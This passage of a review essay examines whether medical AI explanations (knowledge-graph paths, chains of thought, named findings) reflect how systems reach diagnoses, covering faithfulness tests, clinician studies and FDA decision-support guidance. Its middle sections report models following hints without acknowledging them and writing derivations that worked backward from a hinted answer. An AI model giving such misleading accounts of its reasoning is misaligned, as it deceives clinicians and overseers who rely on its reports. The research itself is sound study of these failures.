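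Pham and colleagues also found that facts can be relevant without being sufficient. They gave the language model the complete graph and added notes about which facts mattered most for the question. The notes raised accuracy from 62.8% to 69.0% on intact graphs but lowered it from 55.4% to 47.4% on cut ones, presumably because they drew attention to related facts that did not settle the question. A separate check for sufficient evidence raised accuracy on cut graphs to 67.9%, but it made the system too cautious with similar distractors, where accuracy fell to 60.1%, slightly below the 62.1% without any notes. The cut graphs may also have been easy to identify, because about 99% of them contained an entity labelled "Unknown".

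### Scoring where an answer came from

Another approach is to record how the system produced each answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give an answer 1 point if a query on the graph produced it. It gets 0.5 if the graph produced only a list of candidates and the language model chose among them from memory, and 0 if the model answered entirely from memory. The average is the knowledge-grounded rate, and

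Faithful-F1 = knowledge-grounded rate × F1 for the answers.

In the blood pressure example, a system might query the graph for all suitable drugs and then let the model decide from memory which are safe in pregnancy. That answer would get 0.5, even though the step that matters most for safety didn't use the graph.

Knowledge-grounded rates show differences between systems that accuracy does not. On a standard set of general questions, GPT-4.1-mini without any graph had an F1 of 46.4 when it reasoned step by step, but its knowledge-grounded rate was zero. On a harder set, an existing graph-searching method had a rate of 37.1, which means much of its output still depended on the model's memory. Liu and colleagues reached 69.1 by also using graph queries to check conditions such as a person's nationality.

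When the query itself produces the answer, the system did compute it by following the displayed path, so the first premise of the transparency argument holds. But the language model still chose which relations to follow, and the path doesn't explain that choice. The combined score, Faithful-F1, also doesn't show whether the answers from the graph are the correct ones. Suppose half of a system's answers come from the graph and are all wrong, while the other half come from the model's memory and are all right. The grounded rate and F1 are both 0.5, so Faithful-F1 is 0.25. It would still be 0.25 if the graph's answers were all right and the remembered ones all wrong. A hospital would need to know the accuracy for each source separately.

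### When the question changes but the chain does not

Most medical language models answer without such a query, so the evidence has to come from tests of the chain of thought. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice medical questions. One kind of test changed a clinical detail, such as the patient's age or sex, the severity of an illness or the presence of a fever, then checked whether the new detail appeared in the chain and whether the answer changed. When a question about preventing acute mountain sickness was changed to one about chronic mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

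The table shows results for the 11 open-weight models. Xu and colleagues did not store the chains of the three commercial models. The two figures marked with an asterisk follow from the others by subtraction.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new detail | 7.6%* | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6%* |

The 72.9% is the paper's main result, but an unchanged answer proves little by itself. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old need the same drug, a model that reasons well will recommend it to both. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

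The evidence therefore comes mainly from the missing detail in the chain, but this omission may also be harmless. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model could take a new detail into account without repeating it, just as a doctor explaining a choice of drug may not mention the patient's age if it makes no difference. A second language model that judged the chains by their meaning found a similar rate, 74.3%, so different wording does not explain the result. However, this second model could not detect whether the first had considered a detail that it left out.

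The 16.6% of cases in the lower right are harder to explain away, because the answer changed after the edit but the chain did not mention the new detail. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. One of these answers treated a patient with signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as non-urgent after the age or sex in the case description was changed.

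Two further tests avoid the problem of unmentioned details. In the first, Xu and colleagues damaged the chains by cutting them short, deleting steps or replacing important words, and let the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, and for 11 of the 14 models the difference was at most 1.6 percentage points. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could solve it again. In the second test, nine models answered without writing a chain, which raised accuracy by a median of 0.4 points. This shows that the models didn't need a chain for these questions, but a model may still use a chain when it writes one.

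Together, the tests make it unlikely that these chains usually determined the answers. Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it does not determine the answer, and unfaithful if it also misdescribes what did. A decorative chain can still help a doctor check an answer if its medical statements are true.

Most of the models were small or old, so the results may not hold for current frontier models. The open models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial ones were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

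### Removing the evidence that a chain cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested larger commercial models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 100 exam questions, the model wrote up to five steps and supported each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

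The researchers changed the question and let the model write a new chain, so this tests whether the cited evidence was necessary but leaves the written step itself untested. Medical cases also contain much redundant evidence. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of bacteria, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Without the silver hair, the other signs would probably still be enough, so a low figure is compatible with a model that used all the signs.

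Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and interpret this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But the two rates apply to very different numbers of questions. ChatGPT-5 originally had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 percentage points after the deletions, so overall they spoiled slightly more answers than they corrected.

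Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one by one. The answer changed in 23.3% of cases, less often when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and then add plausible reasons.

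A simpler explanation is that a model tends to be less certain when it is wrong, so its answer changes easily no matter what the researchers remove. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Bolla and colleagues measured this by asking every question ten times, which allows a rough comparison.

| Model | Repeated answers that differed, with nothing removed | Answers that changed after a cited concept was removed |
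|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

Removing a concept clearly affected MedGemma and DeepSeek-R1. For OpenBioLLM, random variation could account for nearly all the changes if both tests used the same settings. The 23.3% may therefore overstate how many of the cited concepts were necessary.

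Agreement between models is also weak evidence that their reasons are sound. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8% on average. Part of this gap may come from wording, since one model might write "cleft palate" where another writes "congenital dysmorphic features". An ontology could help by mapping both phrases to concepts and showing how those concepts are related.

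### Whether a chain can be faithful if it omits a hint

Afolabi and colleagues also added a line to the questions, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the suggested option in 74% to 85% of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. In explaining these answers, Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models almost never did. A subtler influence, three worked examples in which the right answer was always B, had little effect, and the models hardly ever chose B wrongly afterwards.

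*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relies on results like these to argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model's output. It defines a faithful chain as one that contains steps affecting the answer and includes all the critical causes. It cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using a hint in only about 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In another example, a trigonometry prompt included the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like a derivation, but an analysis of its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the 4.

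The issue matters in medicine because developers often rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or safety argument depended on treating the chain as an account of the model's computation.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a referral letter that says "probable pneumonia" may lead a model to look for signs of pneumonia and write that the patient has a cough, a fever and a shadow on the X-ray. If the model then diagnoses pneumonia because of these findings, the chain accurately describes part of how it reached the diagnosis, although it omits the letter's influence.

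Barez and colleagues accept part of this. They do not require a chain to list every internal computation, and they describe some incomplete chains as "lossy, not false". But they count a hint that changes the answer as a critical cause, so they consider a chain that omits it unfaithful. They mention the objection only briefly and answer that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous.

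The reply supports the first premise of the transparency argument but not the third. The written findings may have helped produce the diagnosis, but something outside them, the referring doctor's letter, also affected it. The doctor would want to know about the letter, because an independent diagnosis of pneumonia is stronger evidence than one that repeats the referring doctor's guess. A tester can check whether the letter's influence passed through the chain by keeping the letter and editing the chain, for example by changing "shadow on the X-ray" to "clear X-ray". If the diagnosis stays the same, the findings were probably not the reason for it.

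Both sides see some value in chains. Barez and colleagues recommend that people keep using them to communicate and to monitor models, and that developers report faithfulness tests whenever they present a chain as an explanation.

### Correcting the findings in NeRD

*NeRD* comes closer to an ontological path that a doctor can use, because it tests what happens when somebody corrects the path. The system diagnoses skin conditions from photographs. An algorithm first learned simple rules, such as "this finding is present and that one is absent", from findings that experts had annotated. For each training image, the developers selected the rules that applied and belonged to the correct diagnosis, removed repetitions, and wrote the remaining findings as a short explanation. They then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images, to produce such explanations followed by a diagnosis.

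As in MedReason, the correct answer therefore helped to determine the training text, and the model learns to imitate explanations built from the rules rather than run the rules itself. But the explanations are short, with about six findings, compared with the 28 that a concept bottleneck model scores for the same images. On Derm7pt, the melanoma dataset from the tests of concept bottleneck models, NeRD got 80.8% of the diagnoses right, and 76.8% of the findings it mentioned were correct. An ordinary neural network without findings got 81.8% of the diagnoses right.

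Three experts with training in dermatology also read explanations for Derm7pt without seeing the images, and judged how likely melanoma was. They did best with NeRD's explanations, scoring an average of 1.17 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 0.67 when the text listed every annotated finding. Short explanations may therefore be easier to use than complete ones, although removing one or two findings from NeRD's text lowered the score to 0.83. The explanations came from the training set, so they contained expert annotations and not the trained model's own findings.

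For 73 of the 395 test images, the model had given a wrong diagnosis and at least one wrong finding. To test correction, the researchers replaced the wrong findings with the dataset's annotations, put the corrected explanation in the prompt and had the model generate a new diagnosis. They did the same with a concept bottleneck model.

| | NeRD | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Cases corrected | 73 | 82 |
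| Average number of findings corrected per case | 2.26 | 6.56 |
| Accuracy on all images before correction | 80.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy on all images after correction | 85.8% | 83.0% |
| Wrong diagnoses that became right | 20 | 16 |

This is better evidence of faithfulness than most of the medical tests described above, because the researchers changed the written findings without changing the patient's image. The diagnosis seems to have depended on those findings in at least some cases. NeRD also needed only about 8 corrected findings for each diagnosis that became right, compared with about 34 for the concept bottleneck model.

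However, 53 of the 73 diagnoses stayed wrong even though every finding in the explanation now matched the experts' annotations. The six or so findings may not have been enough to identify a melanoma, or the model may have relied on something else in the image. The developers could distinguish these possibilities by giving the model the corrected findings without the image, or with another patient's image.

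The test also favours correction because it has only two possible diagnoses, melanoma and not melanoma, and any change to a wrong one makes it right. Some of the 20 might have changed after any edit to the prompt. To check this, the researchers could have replaced a few findings at random.

Most importantly, they corrected findings only in cases they already knew were misdiagnosed, so accuracy could not fall. A dermatologist doesn't know in advance which diagnoses are wrong and would correct mistaken findings wherever they appeared. With 23% of the findings wrong and about six in each explanation, the average explanation contains more than one mistake, so many of the 319 correct diagnoses probably came with wrong findings. Correcting those could make some right diagnoses wrong, as happened with one of the concept bottleneck models on the same dataset.

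## What clinicians can check, and how explanations affect their decisions

A dermatologist can correct a wrong finding in NeRD's explanations only after noticing that it is wrong. The fourth premise of the transparency argument is that readers can notice such errors, and so rely on correct paths and reject wrong ones. Whether they succeed depends on which parts of a path they can check and whether they check them.

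### What a doctor can check at the bedside

Suppose the toy system reports heart failure and displays cardiomegaly, pleural effusion and its rule. A doctor can answer the questions about this path that concern the patient or medicine, but other questions concern the software.

| Question | How to answer it | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this patient have an effusion? | Look at the film or order an ultrasound scan | The doctor |
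| Is the rule sound, and does it fit this patient? | Use medical knowledge or a guideline | The doctor |
| Does the cited source support the rule? | Read the source | The doctor, given time |
| What does the software count as "cardiomegaly"? | Read the developer's documentation | The hospital |
| Did the path produce the diagnosis? | Read the program or its log, or edit the path and rerun the case | Someone with access to the software |
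| Did anything else affect the diagnosis? | Keep the path fixed and change the rest of the input | Someone with access to the software |

The physicians who approved 95.4% of DeepRare's references were answering a version of the third question. The fourth is easy to overlook because the words on the screen look familiar. *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of programs that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The programs used 44 definitions of the condition. Most were described as following the same international guideline, but they usually left out its criterion for urine output. Even "patient weight" could mean a measured, estimated or ideal weight. A doctor who reads "acute kidney injury" on a screen therefore can't tell which condition the software has predicted,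 or what to do about it.

If the software lets users edit findings, a doctor can partly answer the fifth question by changing one, but this won't reveal a bypass.

An unfaithful path, like a chain of thought that didn't produce the answer, can still help a doctor who can confirm its findings and its rule. Faithfulness matters more when the check is inconclusive. A doctor who can't decide whether a faint shadow is fluid may assume that the software detected something they couldn't. That assumption would be wrong if the diagnosis came from a metal marker in the corner of the film.

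Inconclusive checks are probably common, because experts often disagree about findings. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked clinicians to diagnose skin lesions and to choose the features that justified each diagnosis from a fixed list. The agreement between two clinicians is

2 × number of shared features / total number of features that the two chose.

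If two clinicians each choose two features and share one, their agreement is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. The average for pairs who saw the same image was 0.28, and agreement between the software and the clinicians was about the same (0.27). Some pairs had presumably reached different diagnoses, which lowers the figure. Still, a dermatologist who disagrees with a displayed feature has only weak evidence that the software is wrong, since colleagues disagree with each other about as much.

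### Why higher accuracy can hide worse checking

Studies of explanations measure trust, diagnostic accuracy, or accuracy in the cases where the software is wrong. Only the last directly tests whether doctors notice errors, and it can fall while the other two rise. Suppose software diagnoses 100 patients and is right about 85. This table uses invented numbers for the doctors' correct diagnoses.

| What doctors see | Software right (85 patients) | Software wrong (15 patients) | All 100 patients |
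|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Diagnosis with a persuasive path | 78 | 5 | 83 |

When doctors see the path, their accuracy rises by four percentage points, but they catch 33% of the software's errors, down from 60%. They improve by agreeing with the software more often, without getting better at judging when to agree.

### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Chanda and colleagues came close to testing an ontological path. Their ontology lists ten criteria for melanoma, such as grey patterns, and eight for a nevus, an ordinary mole. A neural network detects the criteria in an image, and the software diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of the melanoma criteria. The clinician sees the names of the detected criteria, with outlines of the areas where the network found them.

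The study had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart: first alone, then with the software's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that they identified correctly.

| | Alone | With the diagnosis | With the diagnosis and explanation |
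|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the software | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the software was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The software's diagnosis alone produced most of the gain in accuracy. Adding explanations raised accuracy by a further 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Yet the explanations raised the clinicians' trust in the software by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%. Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9). The explanations may therefore have had no effect on this agreement or a harmful one, but they are unlikely to have made clinicians much better at rejecting wrong advice.

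Clinicians' trust also did not vary with the software's uncertainty. The display distinguished strong evidence for a criterion from weak evidence, but average trust on a ten-point scale was 6.95 when the software's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was not. Trust did vary with whether clinicians agreed with the diagnosis. Over the two phases with software support, it averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.8 when they disagreed.

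One of the displayed criteria, "melanoma simulator", was almost impossible to check. It means a nevus that resembles a melanoma, so it restates the diagnosis instead of giving a reason for it. It was the software's most common explanation for a nevus. One of the dermatologists who annotated the training images knew the correct diagnoses and had chosen this label for most of the nevi.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin lesions under magnification, gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used dermoscopy had the largest drop in accuracy. This makes sense if people need expertise to check an explanation, so explanations may help least in hospitals that lack specialists.

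The study tested a very short path, consisting of a list of findings and a rule that counts them. A chain of several rules might be harder to check, or might give the reader more chances to spot a mistake. The clinicians saw the named criteria and the outlines together, so the study can't separate their effects.

A follow-up with 76 dermatologists had a more favourable result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 79.9% when dermatologists saw only the software's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw an explanation, a significant difference. This time the software displayed only its most confident explanation, which may have been easier to use. But the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so practice may have contributed. With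 explanations, they also disagreed with the software less often, in 95 of 753 cases instead of 109. Since the software had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on its internal test images, agreeing with it more often would raise accuracy even if nobody checked the explanations.

The new software was also less transparent in one respect. In the first study, the criteria on the screen determined the diagnosis. To improve accuracy, the developers of the new software gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the criteria, so the diagnosis no longer had to follow from the criteria shown. Dermatologists could not have discovered this from the display.

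### Clinicians who saw deliberately biased advice

A more severe test is to give clinicians bad advice on purpose, as Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each saw nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them received the software's predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

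When clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, their diagnostic accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above baseline. A systematically biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate this drop.

These explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For the network that relied on a metal marker, the equivalent would be a heatmap that highlights the marker in the corner of the film. Clinicians' accuracy did not recover even though the explanations showed the fault. This is strong evidence against assuming the fourth premise, because even an explanation that reveals the fault may not protect the patient.

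A highlighted area shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not why. A doctor who sees a bone highlighted may suppose that the model found something relevant nearby, whereas the written rule "low bone density, therefore pneumonia" would look absurd. Defenders of ontological paths can therefore plausibly argue that written reasons make errors easier to spot. Chanda and colleagues make a similar point and designed their named criteria to supply the missing reasons, but clinicians in their study were no better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw the criteria.

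The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the software's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap, so the heatmap did not add a significant improvement. In another, 118 people who were not medical experts understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than two other types of explanation.

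### Written reasoning from a language model

Written reasoning gives a doctor more to check than a heatmap does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasoning with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. A control group worked without a language model. The other three groups each received a different kind of output from GPT-4, an older model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

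The group with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with a diagnosis alone. But GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to write out its reasoning (80% of cases) than when it was not (75%), so part of the benefit came from better advice.

The radiologists still did better with the step-by-step reasoning after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for the correctness of the diagnoses and explanations. The researchers also looked only at cases in which GPT-4's output was equally correct in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. The reasoning itself may therefore have helped, but how much is uncertain.

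The next table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched GPT-4's first diagnosis.

| GPT-4's output | Diagnosis alone | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and explanation right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but radiologists followed wrong advice equally often whether they saw the diagnosis with reasoning or alone. They also accepted a correct diagnosis about as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right. Some may have recognised the disease themselves and ignored the text, and the rows cover different cases. Still, the figures provide little evidence that radiologists checked the reasoning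 steps and relied on the output accordingly.

The result for ranked lists matters for rare diseases because DeepRare and RaDaR both present their suggestions this way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five can look complete, so a physician stops considering other options.

### The randomised trial of RaDaR

Chen and colleagues also tested whether RaDaR, their language model for rare diseases, helps physicians. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to two groups, and 76 finished the trial. Each physician diagnosed five real cases unaided and then reconsidered them. For the second attempt, the control group could search the internet but not use language models, while the other group could use the internet and RaDaR.

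Unaided physicians were right in 11.5% of cases in the control group and 13.3% in the RaDaR group. With help, these figures rose to 28.0% and 49.4%, a large difference of 21.4 points between the groups. The physicians who used RaDaR spent no longer on each case.

The trial can't show whether RaDaR's reasoning contributed, because one group received both the suggestions and the reasoning and the other received neither. The suggestions alone could explain the gain. The cases came from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, where RaDaR's first five suggestions included the correct disease for about two thirds of patients in a separate test. A physician could have done well by picking the most plausible suggestion without reading the reasoning. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group that saw only the suggestions.

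Another way to isolate the effect of an explanation is to replace it with a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians chose an insulin dose in ten cases, first alone, then with the software's recommended dose, and then with an explanation as well. The researchers had shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that it attached the wrong contribution to each feature of the patient. If a shuffled explanation reassures clinicians as much as the real one, the reassurance cannot come from its content.

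Chen and colleagues also asked the physicians to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Physicians gave a rating of 4 or 5 to 27.1% of the wrong diagnoses in the control group and 65.9% of those in the RaDaR group.

| | Internet only | Internet and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 56 | 89 |
| Wrong, with confidence of 1 to 3 | 105 | 31 |
| Wrong, with confidence of 4 or 5 | 39 | 60 |
| Total | 200 | 180 |

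RaDaR reduced the number of errors, but confident errors rose from about 20% to 33% of all diagnoses. A confident physician may not order another test or ask a colleague, as an unsure one might. The analysis was exploratory, and the confidence could have come from the suggestions, the reasoning or both. Chen and colleagues call for safeguards against overconfidence before hospitals use the model.

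### Whether validation should replace explanation

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) appeared before most of the studies, but results like these support its argument. It argues that current methods are unlikely to give trustworthy explanations of decisions about individual patients, and that confidence in a system should come from thorough validation. This means measuring the system's accuracy on new patients, both at the hospitals that supplied the training data and elsewhere.

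In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic and colleagues make a related case against requiring explanations of black-box models. They warn that post hoc explanations give users a false impression of understanding, or "ersatz understanding" (quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*). This objection applies to NEURON's narratives and to the rules that Almughamisi and colleagues apply to heatmaps, but much less to a system like MYCIN, whose rules compute the result.

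Pierce and colleagues likewise hold that accuracy is enough to justify a decision about today's patient. Medicine has often worked this way. Sailors ate citrus fruit to prevent scurvy long before anyone knew why it worked, and doctors prescribed aspirin without understanding its mechanism. Causal explanations matter mainly for future patients, because they help researchers improve care. Pierce and colleagues make an exception for the meaning of terms, which must be clear from the start because no one can judge a prediction's accuracy without knowing what it predicts. They also point out that the comparison with aspirin is imperfect, because aspirin works the same way every year, while some algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital would have to repeat validation after each change.

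Validation can expose faults that doctors miss on the screen. A network that relies on one hospital's metal marker will do badly at a hospital without the marker, and testers will see the drop in accuracy even if nobody finds the cause. Testers will also see that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, provided they report false positives by age.

Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that clinicians can't justify or challenge recommendations they don't understand. A displayed path gives clinicians named findings to dispute, but disputing a finding can change the diagnosis only if the software used that finding to reach it. If the software produced the path afterwards to justify the diagnosis, it will still report heart failure even when a doctor proves that there is no effusion.

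Explanations might also help patients understand and consent to their care, but Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests. A doctor who tells a patient that the software diagnosed heart failure because of fluid around the lungs is making a claim about how the software reached its diagnosis, which may be wrong. It is safer to describe the fluid as a finding the doctor has confirmed.

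Chanda and colleagues reply to Ghassemi and colleagues that validation alone is not enough, because doctors will benefit from a reliable system only if they have justified trust in it. Their explanations did increase trust, but justified trust should be higher when the software is right than when it is wrong, and a general increase doesn't show this difference.

The most important reply is that validation might show that a system is right for 90% of patients, but it doesn't tell a doctor whether the next patient is among the other 10%. Borra and colleagues argue that explanations let physicians compare a prediction with medical knowledge and detect reliance on artefacts. As with the ontology support score for chest X-rays, this can work only if wrong diagnoses come with suspicious paths more often than right ones do. For example, if a system makes 1,000 diagnoses and 100 are wrong, a larger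 share of those 100 than of the 900 right ones must have suspicious paths.

| How often doctors find the path suspicious | Error rate among suspicious paths | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of wrong diagnoses, 10% of right ones | 60/150 = 40% | 40/850 ≈ 5% |
| 10% of wrong diagnoses, 10% of right ones | 10/100 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |

In the first case, the doctor can use the path to decide what to recheck. In the second, the path gives no information about which diagnoses are wrong, however sensible it sounds. A hospital can find out which case applies by testing its doctors on past patients whose correct diagnoses have since been confirmed, including some the software got wrong. The doctors would review the software's diagnoses with and without the paths. The difference in how many wrong diagnoses they reject would measure the paths' benefit, and the difference in how many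 correct ones they reject would measure the harm.

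## What regulators require and what evidence would meet it

The main US and EU rules on medical software contain several requirements about explanations. Such rules could require explanations to be faithful, meaning that they describe the actual computation, or could require developers only to disclose the software's inputs, general logic and sources. Most current texts require disclosure, although some of their wording makes little sense unless the explanation is also faithful. The rules do not specifically require anyone to test whether doctors catch more errors with a reasoning path than without one.

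### The US exemption for reviewable software

In the United States, software for diagnosing disease is normally a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require a review before the developer sells it. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software has to meet all four of these criteria:

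1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

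The criteria are law, but the guidance is final and non-binding, and describes the FDA's current thinking. It replaced a version from three weeks earlier after a minor correction. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, mentions that the 2022 guidance had drawn criticism.

The toy X-ray system analyses a medical image, so it fails the first criterion and is a device, no matter how clear its reasoning path is. The same applies to Almughamisi and colleagues' chest X-ray systems. It also applies to NeRD, because the FDA counts images taken for dermatology as medical images.

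One of the agency's examples is software that takes a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if a professional reviews and finalises the result. If the same software also analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device under the agency's oversight. This boundary is almost exactly the one between the toy system's network and its rule.

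If the hospital removed the network and had a radiologist enter "cardiomegaly present" and "pleural effusion present", the remaining rule would no longer analyse an image, but it probably still wouldn't qualify. The FDA's leniency doesn't cover diagnoses based on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources, and no guideline supports the toy rule. The agency also accepts a single recommendation only when no other option is clinically appropriate, and these two findings fit several diagnoses. A program that listed heart failure among the possible causes and cited a guideline for each would be more likely to qualify.

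The FDA also treats a summary of the output of legally marketed image-analysis software as medical information, so the findings need not come from a radiologist. A hospital might therefore connect an authorised X-ray classifier to a separate rule engine that is exempt. The FDA would have reviewed the classifier, but possibly nobody would have checked whether "cardiomegaly" has the same meaning in the classifier's output as in the rule.

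### Rule systems that read text

A text-based system starts in a better position because symptoms, discharge summaries and single laboratory results all count as medical information. In one of the agency's examples of lenient treatment, software gives a professional a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Fan and colleagues' system, which extracts symptoms from records and applies rules in Prolog, resembles that software. But small differences in use or input can change how the agency treats a system.

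| Feature of the system | Treatment under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|
| Patients use it themselves | It is a device, because the exemption covers only software for professionals |
| The decision is urgent | It fails the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
| It analyses a file of the patient's genetic variants | It fails the first criterion, because such a file counts as a pattern |
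| It analyses glucose readings from a continuous monitor | It fails the first criterion for the same reason, although a single glucose result would be acceptable |

Under the third row, DeepRare might qualify when it works from a list of symptoms but not when it also analyses genetic data. Fan and colleagues' system could qualify for use by hospital doctors, but not as an online service that answers patients' questions. Some of their test cases came from such a service.

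The urgency of a medical decision can matter more than the quality of the software's reasoning trace. The agency's examples of software it treats leniently include a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. MYCIN did much the same and could print every rule it used. But bacterial meningitis can kill within a day, so a program that recommended treatment for it would probably count as a device even if its trace were completely faithful.

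The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose and intended users, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values. Developers may use other methods that also enable independent review.

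The agency's recommendation about missing values is useful for rule systems. It means the display for Fan and colleagues' angina rule should show whether the patient had a troponin test. Das's reasoner comes closer to meeting the recommendation because it reports how complete the evidence is.

### Whether the stated basis has to be the real one

The "basis" for a recommendation most naturally means whatever the software relied on to produce it, so a rationale that played no part would not count. Parts of the guidance support this reading. The FDA writes that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion partly because doctors are not told "the key variables that influenced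 the recommendations".

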